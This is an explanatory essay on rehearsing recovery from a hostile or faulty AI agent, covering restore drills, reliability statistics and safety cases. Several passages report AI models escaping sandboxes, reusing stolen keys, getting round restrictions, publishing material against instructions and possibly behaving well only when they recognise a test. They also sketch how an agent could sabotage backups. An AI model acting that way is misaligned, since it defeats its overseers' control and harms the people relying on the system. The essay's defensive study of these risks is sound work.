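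Computer scientists worked on this problem well before language models could use tools. In 2010 Kim, Wang and colleagues presented Retro, a recovery system for Linux computers, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. It is meant to undo an intruder's changes while keeping what legitimate users did afterwards. In normal use Retro records which programs read and wrote what, and builds a graph of the dependencies between them. After an attack, it goes through the following steps:

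1. An administrator points to the intruder's action.
2. Retro returns whatever that action changed to its earlier state.
3. It follows the graph to later actions that used the changed data.
4. It reruns those whose inputs are now different and skips the others.
5. If a rerun changes something in turn, Retro repeats the process from there.

For effects that have already left the computer, it uses compensating actions.

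In the shop, this would mean restoring a stock count to its old value and recalculating the purchase order that an employee based on the false count. An order for another product would stay as it was, because nothing it depended on had changed.

Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten attacks: two real ones, two they designed to be difficult and six from earlier research. Retro could often repair the system without asking a user for help. However, recording made programs take 35% to 127% longer to run, and the log grew by 4 to 150 GB a day depending on the work. To cover 52 days, the shop would have to store between 208 GB and 7.8 TB.

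Retro assumes that the intruder has not taken over the core of the operating system or altered the log. OpenAI's agents had full control of at least one machine, so a log kept there could not have been trusted. The shop needs to send its log to a separate system where the agent's machine can add entries but not change them.

Rerunning an agent can also produce different results from the original run. To avoid this, the shop can reuse the recorded result of each legitimate step instead of calling the model again. If a result depended on a corrupted record, a person should decide what to do.

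### Checking that no access remains

Restoring the database perfectly is of little use if the agent can log back in. The defenders have to list every account, key, active session and scheduled job in the rebuilt system and explain why each one is there. They also need to replace the keys that sign login tokens, because an intruder who has those keys can make new tokens even after the passwords are changed. Then they search shared storage and the agent's memory for credentials or instructions that a later run could pick up.

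The attack team should get a fresh attempt at the restored system, using everything it learned before, because OpenAI's rebuild showed that testing only the old way in is not enough. The exercise should also leave enough time for that attempt. OpenAI's agents took about two days to get out after the rebuild, and other agents reused the signing key six days after it was stolen, so a check that ended after one day would have missed both.

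| Step | Pass condition for the shop |
|---|---|
| Stop | Every copy of the agent is off, and the attack team's next action fails |
| Protect the copies | The attack team cannot alter or delete the protected backups with any credential it held or found |
| Rebuild | Staff finish without using a credential or package store that the agent could reach |
| Choose a recovery point | The chosen copy is older than the first change on the sealed list, and no later copy is clean |
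| Replay | All legitimate orders are present, none of the 180 false values has returned, and no customer has paid twice |
| Verify | Every old credential fails, and the attack team does not get back in during the following week |

The rehearsal fails if any row fails, even if the shop is selling again within the hour.

### When the model recognises the test

An adversarial agent that recognises a replica could behave well until the exercise ends. Staff would then record a quick recovery from very little damage.

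Models already form judgements about whether a system is real. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* describes three incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Its Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. An older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped when it recognised this. Two models can therefore reach the same conclusion about their surroundings and act on it differently, so a model's behaviour in a replica is a poor guide to the worst it might do elsewhere. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing its own goals, so these are not cases of an agent hiding its intentions.

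One response is to run drills unannounced. This works well on staff, who cannot prepare, but less well on a model, which may recognize a drill from the replica's invented customers and sparse traffic even if nobody mentions it. The shop can at least keep its plans out of any calendar, mailbox or chat channel that the agent can read. This secrecy conflicts with the rule that every exercise message should carry the word "exercise", but the facilitator can send marked messages through a channel that is closed to the agent. If the staff are not to know either, one manager on duty must be able to confirm whether an alarm is real.

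It is safer to assume the agent will do the worst its permissions allow. The attack team works out what that is and does it, whether or not the agent has ever shown any sign of doing so. The agent takes no part, so the result doesn't depend on its good behaviour. Some of the scenarios will be far-fetched, and preparing for them costs money. But if the shop can't recover from one of them, taking the permission away is often cheaper than improving recovery. For example, an agent that answers customers doesn't need to read the key to the backup storage.

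This reply holds only if the list of permissions covers everything the agent can do. OpenAI had not granted its agents administrator rights or access to the internet. The shop's second rehearsal, in which the agent also controls its machine and the shared services, accounts for some of the access the list might miss. It can't account for an undiscovered flaw in the backup system itself, which is a good reason to keep one copy offline.

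### Replaying past misbehaviour

A team can also build a test from what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model repeatedly got round restrictions, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, not just single steps, and can pause the session and alert the user.

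To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It gives no counts, and it warns that the model may not have misbehaved in the same way on the second run, because of randomness and because the company could not reconstruct each environment exactly. Some of the improvement could therefore come from runs that happened to go better.

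This was a test of detection, and nobody had to restore anything. In one of the misses, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it ran. That may count as a minor monitoring result, but a recovery test would let the command succeed in a replica, then record which work was lost and how long it took to get it back.

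The same post describes another episode that no recovery procedure could undo. Against its instructions, the model had publicly posted on GitHub a technique for training small language models. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the public contest cited it.

For rehearsing recovery, a script that replays the recorded actions would be more dependable than running the model again. The script would do the same damage every time, so the defenders could not pass just because the model happened to behave well.

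### Attack tests on live systems

European financial firms selected by their supervisors already have to undergo something close to an adversarial rehearsal. DORA requires them to carry out threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the methods of attackers who pose a real threat to the firm, and work on its live production systems. The staff who defend the firm don't know about the test. Under the EU's detailed 2025 rules, the active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, which is long enough to include something like the shop's 45 days of slow corruption.

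These tests avoid two weaknesses of a replica because the system is real and the defenders are unprepared. But no bank will let testers destroy its real backups, so the tests can show whether attackers would reach the backups, but not whether the bank could recover afterwards. A firm could test both by having the testers delete a harmless marker file to prove they can access the backup storage, then having staff recover in a replica as if everything the testers could reach were gone.

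The same division would suit an AI deployment. OpenAI's plans after the July incident include continuous attacks by its own models on its research environments, faster tools for stopping test runs, and clearer rules about who approves restoration. Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure describes a timed restore with an attacker still trying to get in.

None of the surveys, incident reports and tests discussed above includes a full rehearsal, in which someone plays a hostile agent and staff rebuild the system, replay legitimate work and then prove that the agent is no longer in the system. Retro's ten attacks come closest, but they tested only software, without an AI agent or a team under pressure. Companies may well run such rehearsals without publishing the results, since attackers would learn from them which steps had failed.

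## How much a run of successful drills proves

Suppose the online shop has run a restore drill every month for a year and passed all 12. Its managers want to know how likely the next real recovery is to fail. Twelve passes make a very unreliable procedure implausible but are still compatible with one that fails about one time in five.

### What the count shows

Let *p* be the chance that a recovery fails, and suppose that the drills are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of *n* passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

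(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication use the short form if their sample had more than 30 patients.

| Passes, with no failure | 95% upper bound on *p* | Time needed at one drill a month |
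|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 25 years |

The 22% is the failure rate at which a procedure would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12 drills, not an estimate of how often recovery fails. The true rate may be far lower, but 12 drills are not enough to show that.

If one drill fails, the shop needs 93 drills in total, instead of 59, to keep the bound at 5%.

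The bound also depends on whether the shop tests the steps of a recovery separately or together. Suppose it tests stopping the agent, restoring the data and checking the result separately, with 59 successful drills of each. It then has an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate of each step. Adding the three bounds gives 15%, which is too pessimistic because it assumes that every step is as bad as its record allows. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism. Fifty-nine successful drills of the full recovery give a bound of 5% for the whole process, and they also test the handovers between steps.

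In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) states that this kind of calculation is valid only when the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use, the configuration stays fixed, and the check on each result is accurate. Zhao is writing about language-model services, but a drill programme has to meet the same conditions and can easily break all of them.

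### Recovery as a standby system

Like a backup, an emergency shutdown valve can fail unnoticed, for example by sticking years before anyone tries to close it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore rates such equipment by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when needed.

Suppose latent faults arise at a rate of *r* a year, and every *T* years the team runs a complete test and repairs whatever it finds. Just after a test, the chance that a fault is present is zero. It then grows to about *rT* just before the next test, provided *rT* is small. An incident at a random moment meets the average of these, so

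average chance of failure ≈ *rT*/2.

If a fault arises once in ten years on average (*r* = 0.1), yearly testing leaves a 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% chance that the fault is present when recovery is needed. Monthly testing reduces this to 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4%. According to the table in *Iec 61508* (Contini, Copelli and colleagues, 2013), 5% is in the standard's lowest safety level (1% to 10%) and 0.4% is in the next one up.

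The 0.4% for monthly drills is much lower than the 22% from counting passes, although both describe a shop that drills every month, because the formula starts from a known fault rate. A year without a fault shows only, with 95% confidence, that *r* is below about 3 a year. At that rate, the chance that a fault is present on the day of the drill is 22%, as before, and the average over the month is about 12%. The shop would need 30 years of clean drills to show that *r* is below 0.1 a year. The 0.4% is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for *r*, which has to come from another source, such as the shared records of many similar systems.

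*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the formula to systems needed no more than once a year and advises testing far more often than real demands occur. If the shop rolls its agent back every week but drills only once a month, staff will discover most faults during real recoveries, before the next drill.

### Faults that the drill cannot reveal

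The discussion so far has assumed that every test is complete. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, point out that many standard formulas assume that test conditions match real ones and that the test reveals every dangerous hidden fault. A drill that restores a database into an empty test server meets neither assumption.

Let *c* be the coverage, the share of faults that the regular drill can reveal. The others wait for a full test every *L* years. The average becomes

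*c* × *rT*/2 + (1 − *c*) × *rL*/2,

a formula that Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, uses with *L* as the system's lifetime. Suppose the shop's monthly drill reveals 70% of faults, and the other 30% wait five years for a full test. With *r* = 0.1, the revealed faults contribute 0.3% and the others 7.5%, for a total of 7.8%.

| Regular drill | Full test | Average chance of failure |
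|---|---|---|
| None | Every month | 0.4% |
| None | Every year | 5.0% |
| Monthly, 70% coverage | Every 5 years | 7.8% |
| Daily, 70% coverage | Every 5 years | 7.5% |
| Monthly, 90% coverage | Every 5 years | 2.9% |
| Monthly, 70% coverage | Every year | 1.8% |

Drilling daily instead of monthly barely helps, because repeating the drill doesn't reveal faults it can't detect. Raising coverage to 90% cuts the figure by more than half, and so does adding a yearly full test. A yearly full test on its own works better than the monthly drill combined with a full test every five years.

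HSE gives the example of a valve that operators can test fully only during a plant shutdown, every four years. Its average chance of failure is 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even an hourly partial test could not bring it below 1.4%. The 70% figure is also realistic for valves. Valve Magazine (2017) estimates about 70% coverage for a test that only confirms that a valve can travel its full distance, and less if the valve must also shut tightly.

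Nobody has published a comparable figure for restoring an AI agent. The shop can make a rough estimate by listing known faults from its own and other companies' incidents, planting each in a replica, and counting how many the monthly drill catches. The estimate will probably overstate the share of faults the drill catches, since the list leaves out faults that nobody has thought of. GitLab's hourly restores add up to more than 8,700 a year. If they all succeeded, the bound on the failure rate would be near 0.03%, but it would cover only whether a snapshot restores.

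### Drills that repeat one another

Restoring the same database to the same server every month adds little evidence after the first success. Suppose a team passes 60 drills by repeating each of six scenarios ten times, and a scenario always turns out the same way. The team has only six independent results. Even if the six scenarios are a random sample of real incidents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 39%, instead of the 5% that 60 independent successes would give.

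Agent benchmarks have the same problem. *AgentS4D* (2026) contains many test cases derived from 76 source tasks. It estimates the uncertainty in its results by resampling whole tasks with all their cases, so that ten variants of one task don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The shop can treat its scenarios the same way.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that measures the effect. It has two numbers: *x*, the overall chance of failure, and *λ*, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance of *n* passes in a row is

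(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

When *λ* = *x*, the drills are independent and the chance of passing all *n* reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. A recovery procedure that fails 20% of the time then has a 7% chance of passing 12 drills. If *λ* = 0.8, failures cluster and the chance is 46%. If *λ* = 1, it is 80% regardless of the number of drills.

Salako and Zhao then considered an assessor who thought there was a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated. They calculated the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt after a run without failure. It rose with each success at first, then peaked and fell towards zero as the run grew longer.

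Confidence can fall as a perfect record grows because the record becomes harder to explain as luck and easier to explain by tests that are too easy or a check that can't detect failure. This fall is a worst case, so a real assessor need not lose confidence after every success. Still, repeating the same drill can't remove the doubt. The shop can address it by occasionally planting a fault, such as a backup with a missing table, and confirming that the drill fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a second paper by the same two researchers (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds cases in which a record with some failures gives more confidence than a spotless one.

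### The wrong mix of situations

Teams often choose drills to find faults, so they pick hard cases. This is a good use of drills, but it means that the share of drills that fail is not a reliable estimate of how often real recoveries will fail. Zhao notes that teams can correct for this by weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in use.

Suppose the shop runs ten drills on accidental deletions, which all succeed, and ten on slow corruption, of which two fail. The raw failure rate is 2 in 20, or 10%. If nine out of ten real incidents are deletions and the rest are slow corruption, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The managers need the weighted rate, because it estimates how often recovery would fail in real incidents, though both percentages are very uncertain with so few drills.

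An announced drill can overstate how well recovery works, because staff have had time to prepare. If ten of the shop's 12 drills were announced and held in the afternoon, only the other two give much evidence about a surprise failure at night, and two passes leave an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The shop could still count all 12 as evidence that the backups load, because that doesn't depend on the time of day or on advance notice.

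### Old results after a change

A team that changes its agent's model, prompt, tools or database layout every month never tests the same system twice. On the strictest view, each version has only one pass, which gives an upper bound of 95% on its failure rate. Discarding all the older results is too strict if only the prompt changed, but keeping them all assumes that the change had no effect. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) observes that uncertainty about a change's effect often outweighs the old data.

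Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, counted winter tests as partial evidence for a self-driving car's safety in summer. They assumed an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident beforehand that the car was very reliable in each season. In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could stand in for about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually stopped helping, because it could not show whether summer was more dangerous.

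That ratio comes from one worked example, so it should not be applied to restore drills. The car also stayed the same in that example, and the paper leaves changes to the system for later work. An agent with a new model is a harder case, because there may be little reason to be 90% confident that it is no worse than the old one.

The shop can keep more of its evidence if it records more than the software versions. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes storing, with each piece of evidence, a list of the inputs that produced it and their versions. When the shop changes its database layout, it can then search for every result that relied on the old one. The measured time to copy files from storage may still be valid, but a test of the agent's refund tool probably won't be.

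### Backups that fail together

Two backups look much safer than one. If each has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail about 0.3% of the time. (Multiplying 5% by 5% gives slightly less, because both copies are most likely to have a fault at the same time, just before the yearly test.)

Yokogawa also gives a version of the formula for two channels that may share a cause of failure. With complete tests, it is

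⅓(1 − *β*)²(*rT*)² + ½*βrT*,

where *β* is the share of faults that disable both at once. For the shop's yearly test, a *β* of only 10% raises the result from 0.3% to 0.8%, and shared faults account for about two-thirds of it. Testing more often shrinks the left-hand term much faster than the right-hand one, so shared faults come to dominate.

PocketOS's volume backups shared a cause of failure with the data they protected, because one command deleted both. Less obvious shared causes include a common password, an encryption key stored in only one place, or an export program that leaves the same table out of every copy. Using different software for each copy helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail together, partly because some inputs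 are difficult for everyone. For example, a very large or oddly formatted table might make two unrelated backup tools fail.

### Why testing cannot support very strong claims

Littlewood and Strigini's paper is mainly about how much anyone can learn from a system that has not failed. They had in mind requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) for equipment on passenger aircraft.

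They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as results come in. For an observer who starts with almost no idea of the rate, the chance that a system which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* = *t*₀, the probability is one half. With no other evidence, an observer who has seen a year without failure has only an even chance of seeing another. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

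Better evidence from before the test can justify more confidence, but then most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who runs a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, this person must already have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

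Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. In test data from a command and control system, total running time had to grow almost twelvefold for the estimated mean time between failures to rise less than fourfold. The most active faults show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault. After a failed drill, a team therefore can't simply fix the problem and count the next success as part of its earlier run.

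Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, although some readers have credited it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and cheap computers now allow far more tests than in 1993. But as the number of tests grows, doubts about the test equipment and the check on the results start to matter more than the number of tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also acknowledges the basic difficulty.

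Most companies do not need their backups to be as reliable as aviation systems. An automated job that restores a different, randomly chosen backup every day can reach 299 independent passes in ten months. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 recoveries would take about 30,000 passes, or 82 years of daily drills. Few exercises that involve staff will ever reach even 59 passes.

### Adding evidence from before the drills

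Bayesian researchers have responded with methods that make the prior evidence explicit but don't require a complete prior. An assessor may know that the backup software has a good record elsewhere, or that engineers have checked the restore script line by line. Turning this into a complete prior is hard because few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then takes the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with them could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failure.

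For example, suppose the shop has good grounds to be 80% sure that its restore procedure contains no relevant fault, but has no idea how bad a fault would be. Before any drills, the chance that the next recovery fails could be as high as 20%, because a fault might cause failure every time. Twelve successful drills rule out a fault that severe, and a very mild fault would do little harm. The worst remaining case is a fault that causes failure about 8% of the time, which is rare enough for 12 drills to miss but frequent enough to matter. Allowing for the chance that there is no fault, the chance that the next recovery fails is now at most 0.7%.

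| Future recoveries | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 19% |

The drills are good evidence about the near future, but over 1,000 recoveries almost all of the original 20% doubt returns. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this pattern to support introducing a new aircraft type gradually. Test flights can't show that the type will be safe for its whole life of perhaps a hundred million flights, but together with confidence from the design process, they may be enough for six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support the next six with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that applies the same idea, called confidence bootstrapping, to self-driving cars. The shop could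 likewise let its agent refund ten orders a day at first and raise the limit as successful recoveries accumulate.

The 0.7% depends on the 80%, so if the shop made up the 80%, the 0.7% is made up too. Littlewood and Strigini warned that developers often make strong claims for their methods with little data behind them, and in their 2011 article they complain that the industry still collects too little. It is also bold to assume that a procedure has zero faults when its surroundings keep changing. The method's advantage is that it makes the assumption explicit, so someone can ask for the evidence.

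### Why averages fail against an adversary

All these calculations assume that nobody chooses which incidents occur. The shop's weighted failure rate was 2% because slow corruption, for which recovery failed in two drills out of ten, accounts for only a tenth of real incidents. An adversarial agent can choose slow corruption every time. If the two drills failed because the damage was older than the oldest backup, the agent can also create that condition, making the chance of a failed recovery close to 100%.

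Rare faults show the problem most clearly. Zhao recalls a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these improves ordinary reliability less than fixing one fault that appears every five years, but an attacker who finds one of the hundred can trigger it immediately.

The standby formula fails for a related reason, because it assumes the incident comes at a random moment. With *r* = 0.1 and complete monthly tests, the backups have a 0.4% chance of being broken when a random incident occurs. An agent that can watch the backups and wait has a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of seeing at least one fault within a year, and a 39% chance within five years. Monthly testing still helps by shortening the time the agent has to exploit a fault, but the agent may not need to wait for one if it can break the backups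 itself.

If an attack team tries 59 times to delete the protected backups and fails each time, the operator still can't claim that the next attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. Attempts by the same people with the same ideas are not a random sample of attacks, and more of them would not fix this. Zhao therefore says that reliability claims do not replace a separate security argument.

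When it tests recovery against an adversary, the shop should report which attack paths it has tried. An attack path is a series of actions the agent could take to make recovery fail, such as reading a key in a shared folder and using it to shorten how long the shop keeps backups. Suppose the shop lists 20 paths, tries 18 in adversarial rehearsals and finds them all blocked. An agent needs only one open path, so this result doesn't make recovery 90% safe. The shop has to treat the two untested paths as open until it has tried them or removed the permissions they depend on.

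The other figure to report is the most harm the agent could do within its permissions. Suppose the payment tool refuses to refund more than $2,000 a day, and the agent's access expires after seven days unless a manager renews it. Even if nobody notices a problem all week, wrong refunds can cost at most $14,000. This calculation doesn't involve probabilities, but it is valid only while both limits are in force. If the daily limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the worst case is losing all the money in the payment account.

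## Using drill results in an AI safety case

Suppose the online shop's managers have to decide whether its agent may keep its write access. They have the results of 12 restore drills, a list of 18 blocked attack paths and a $14,000 limit on wrong refunds. Each covers a different part of a recovery, and a safety case explains how they fit together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and other industries have since adopted them.

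### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "we can restore the orders database in three hours". The evidence might be the log of a drill that took 2 h 40 min. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim, which here is that staff restored a full-size backup, on the storage they would use in an emergency, with only the credentials that would survive an incident. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether staff restored an almost empty test database.

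Safety cases for AI sometimes omit the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, a drill log may accurately record a successful recovery, but the engineer may have used a password that the agent could have changed.

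*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the arguments that developers of the most capable models could use. For current models, they could argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they could argue that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Recovery is a safeguard, so it would support the claim that harm from an AI system's actions stays within a stated limit (a containment claim).

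Feakins and colleagues also object that such cases concentrate on deployment, the stage at which the developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but their safety cases rest on decisions made throughout development. A restore drill is likewise more convincing if the organization can also point to a design decision, such as keeping its backups in an account the agent has no keys to. A safety case also needs updating until the system is retired, or it becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

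### Parallax: a recovery claim without a recovery test

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes an agent design in which recovery is the last defence. The design splits the agent into two programs. The agent process runs the language model and can only propose actions. The engine process checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. Fokou assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent process, so safety depends on the engine.

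The engine's Shield component checks actions. It starts with fixed rules and can go on to pattern matching, a second language model and finally a person. Another component, Chronicle, saves a copy of the affected file before any destructive action. If a harmful action gets past Shield, the user can restore the file with a rollback command.

Each time OpenParallax, the open-source version, starts, the agent process tries four things its sandbox should prevent: writing a file to the host machine, reading a known file there, connecting to an unauthorised network address and getting into the engine process. If any attempt succeeds, the system doesn't start. These checks are useful evidence for a safety case because they are repeated at every launch, but they can't show that the sandbox still works a week later on a machine that hasn't restarted.

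To test Shield, Fokou bypassed the language model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the engine. With default settings, Shield blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the legitimate actions.

Chronicle was switched on during these tests, but Fokou reports results only for blocking, false alarms and speed, not for any restores. The paper's claim that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible" therefore rests on a description of how Chronicle should work, and a safety case that used this claim would have no evidence for it.

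Chronicle exists for attacks like the three that succeeded. One deleted a temporary file, which Chronicle should be able to restore. Restoring a file would not undo the other two. One of them sent data to a plausible-looking web address, and the other listed the machine's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

A restore test could also answer some questions about Chronicle's design:

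- Does it cover databases? Fokou's general principle includes saving state before database writes, but the description of OpenParallax mentions only files and configuration.
- Does it keep enough copies? The default limits are 100 copies and 30 days. If Chronicle discards the oldest copies first, an agent that overwrites 300 files an hour will start to push out the earliest ones after 20 minutes.
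- Does it notice what scripts do? Shield doesn't inspect the contents of a script that the agent writes and then runs. If the script deletes files, Chronicle may not know that it should save them first.

Fokou acknowledges that the whole design fails if someone compromises the engine. The engine contains both Shield and Chronicle, so one flaw could disable prevention and recovery together. A safety case therefore can't count them as independent layers.

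The launch check could easily include a recovery test. The engine would create a throwaway file, overwrite it, roll it back and compare the hashes. This would take moments and show that the basic mechanism works on that machine, but not that it can restore thousands of files or a database.

Fokou also says that Chronicle may not be able to reverse effects on outside systems, such as sent emails, and recommends requiring human approval for these irreversible actions. Approval helps only if the person recognises the harm. In the shop's incident, a manager had approved the agent's proposal to refund late orders automatically.

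### A worked case for one claim

Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent on the Parallax design, keeps its own database backups, and wants to claim that if an approved agent action proves harmful, it will lose at most one hour of data and restore service within four hours.

The word "approved" means that every check before the action has already failed, so the case can't rely on prevention. Both limits should count from the first harmful action. If they counted from detection, recovery from a mistake that nobody noticed for a week could still be recorded as taking four hours. "Service" should mean that customers can place orders and staff can issue refunds by hand, because the agent may have to stay off long after that.

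The shop's earlier drill took 5 h 27 min, which would make the claim false. We assume the shop has since bought storage that copies 500 MB per second, and has practised choosing a recovery point and checking the result. The case then has six parts.

| Part | Test | Result needed | Defeater | What makes the evidence expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Plant harmful changes in a replica at random times | Staff confirm the harm within 30 min | The wrong changes look valid, so no alarm goes off | A new model, prompt or tool |
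| Stopping | Order a stop while refunds are queued | Nothing changes after 35 min | A copy of the agent runs on a machine that nobody listed | A new place where the agent can run |
| Clean copy | Have an engineer find the last clean moment while an attack team tries to delete the backups | The right moment chosen within 1 h, with the backup and log intact | A key that the agent can read also opens the backup storage | A change to permissions, the backup schedule or how long copies are kept |
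| Restoration | Restore the full database in isolation, and a fictitious customer's records in the live system | A checked database within 3 h 40 min, missing at most 1 h of orders | Merging real customers' orders takes longer than merging one fictitious customer's | A new database layout or storage system, or growth beyond 2.4 TB |
| Outside effects | No recovery test is possible for leaks; try to exceed the agent's limits instead | Every attempt fails | Someone has left a key in a file that the agent can read | A new tool or credential, or a higher limit |
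| Resumption | Reopen the shop without the agent, then restart the agent in a replica from the restored state | Customers can order within 4 h; the agent repeats no refund | The agent's memory still contains the false belief that caused the harm | A new agent framework, memory store or model |

How quickly the shop detects the problem affects both limits. If it stops the agent and closes to new orders 35 minutes after the first wrong change, it can restore the database to the moment before that change and lose only 35 minutes of orders. It doesn't need to separate the agent's changes from the customers'. Restoring to that moment requires the database log. Without the log, the shop would have to restore an hourly backup, which might be an hour older, and could lose 95 minutes of orders. The attack team therefore has to try to damage the log as well as the backups.

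The 2.4 TB limit comes from the time budget. Restoration has 160 minutes: 80 for copying, 40 for replaying the log and 40 for checking. At 500 MB per second, 80 minutes is enough to copy 2.4 TB. The database is now 2 TB, so the evidence will expire when it has grown by a fifth, even if nothing else changes. A larger database may also take longer to check, so it would be sensible to repeat the drill sooner.

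#### Detecting and stopping the harm

The claim is false for some mistakes the shop already knows about. The agent that shortened customers' addresses caused no system errors, and six hours passed before anyone raised an alert. The shop could improve its monitoring, exclude mistakes that take this long to notice, or stop the agent from editing addresses in bulk. If it excludes them, it should say so in the claim itself, because a manager may read only the claim.

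OpenAI has published detection times that show what such evidence can look like. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring, and an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In a separate incident in September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The security team received an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

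The September result is better evidence because OpenAI didn't know in advance what the model would do, whereas it had already studied the July incident when it strengthened its monitoring. But September is only one case, and OpenAI measured the times itself.

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. But cutting off the output may not stop a program that the model has already started, so the shop's test needs refunds in the queue when someone gives the order to stop.

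#### The part that no drill can support

The shop can practise reversing a payment in test mode, but this doesn't show that 400 real customers would return their money. Nor can any amount of practice undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. For these effects, the safety case has to be based on what the agent is able to do.

The original claim covers only data loss and service, not wrong refunds. The shop should add a third limit, for example "wrong refunds cost at most $4,000". Its payment tool refuses to refund more than $2,000 a day, but if that limit resets at midnight, an agent that starts issuing wrong refunds at 23:40 could use two days' allowance before staff stop it 35 minutes later. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period would reduce the maximum to $2,000.

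Financial losses are the easier case because they can be capped in dollars. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that some expected damage from AI training could be acceptable if it is well within what the developer can pay, and the developer does pay. This reasoning does not extend to damage without a limit. By that standard, the shop could accept the refunds but not an agent that can read and email every customer's address. It could let the agent send only fixed messages to the customer named in the order, and give it no access to any keys.

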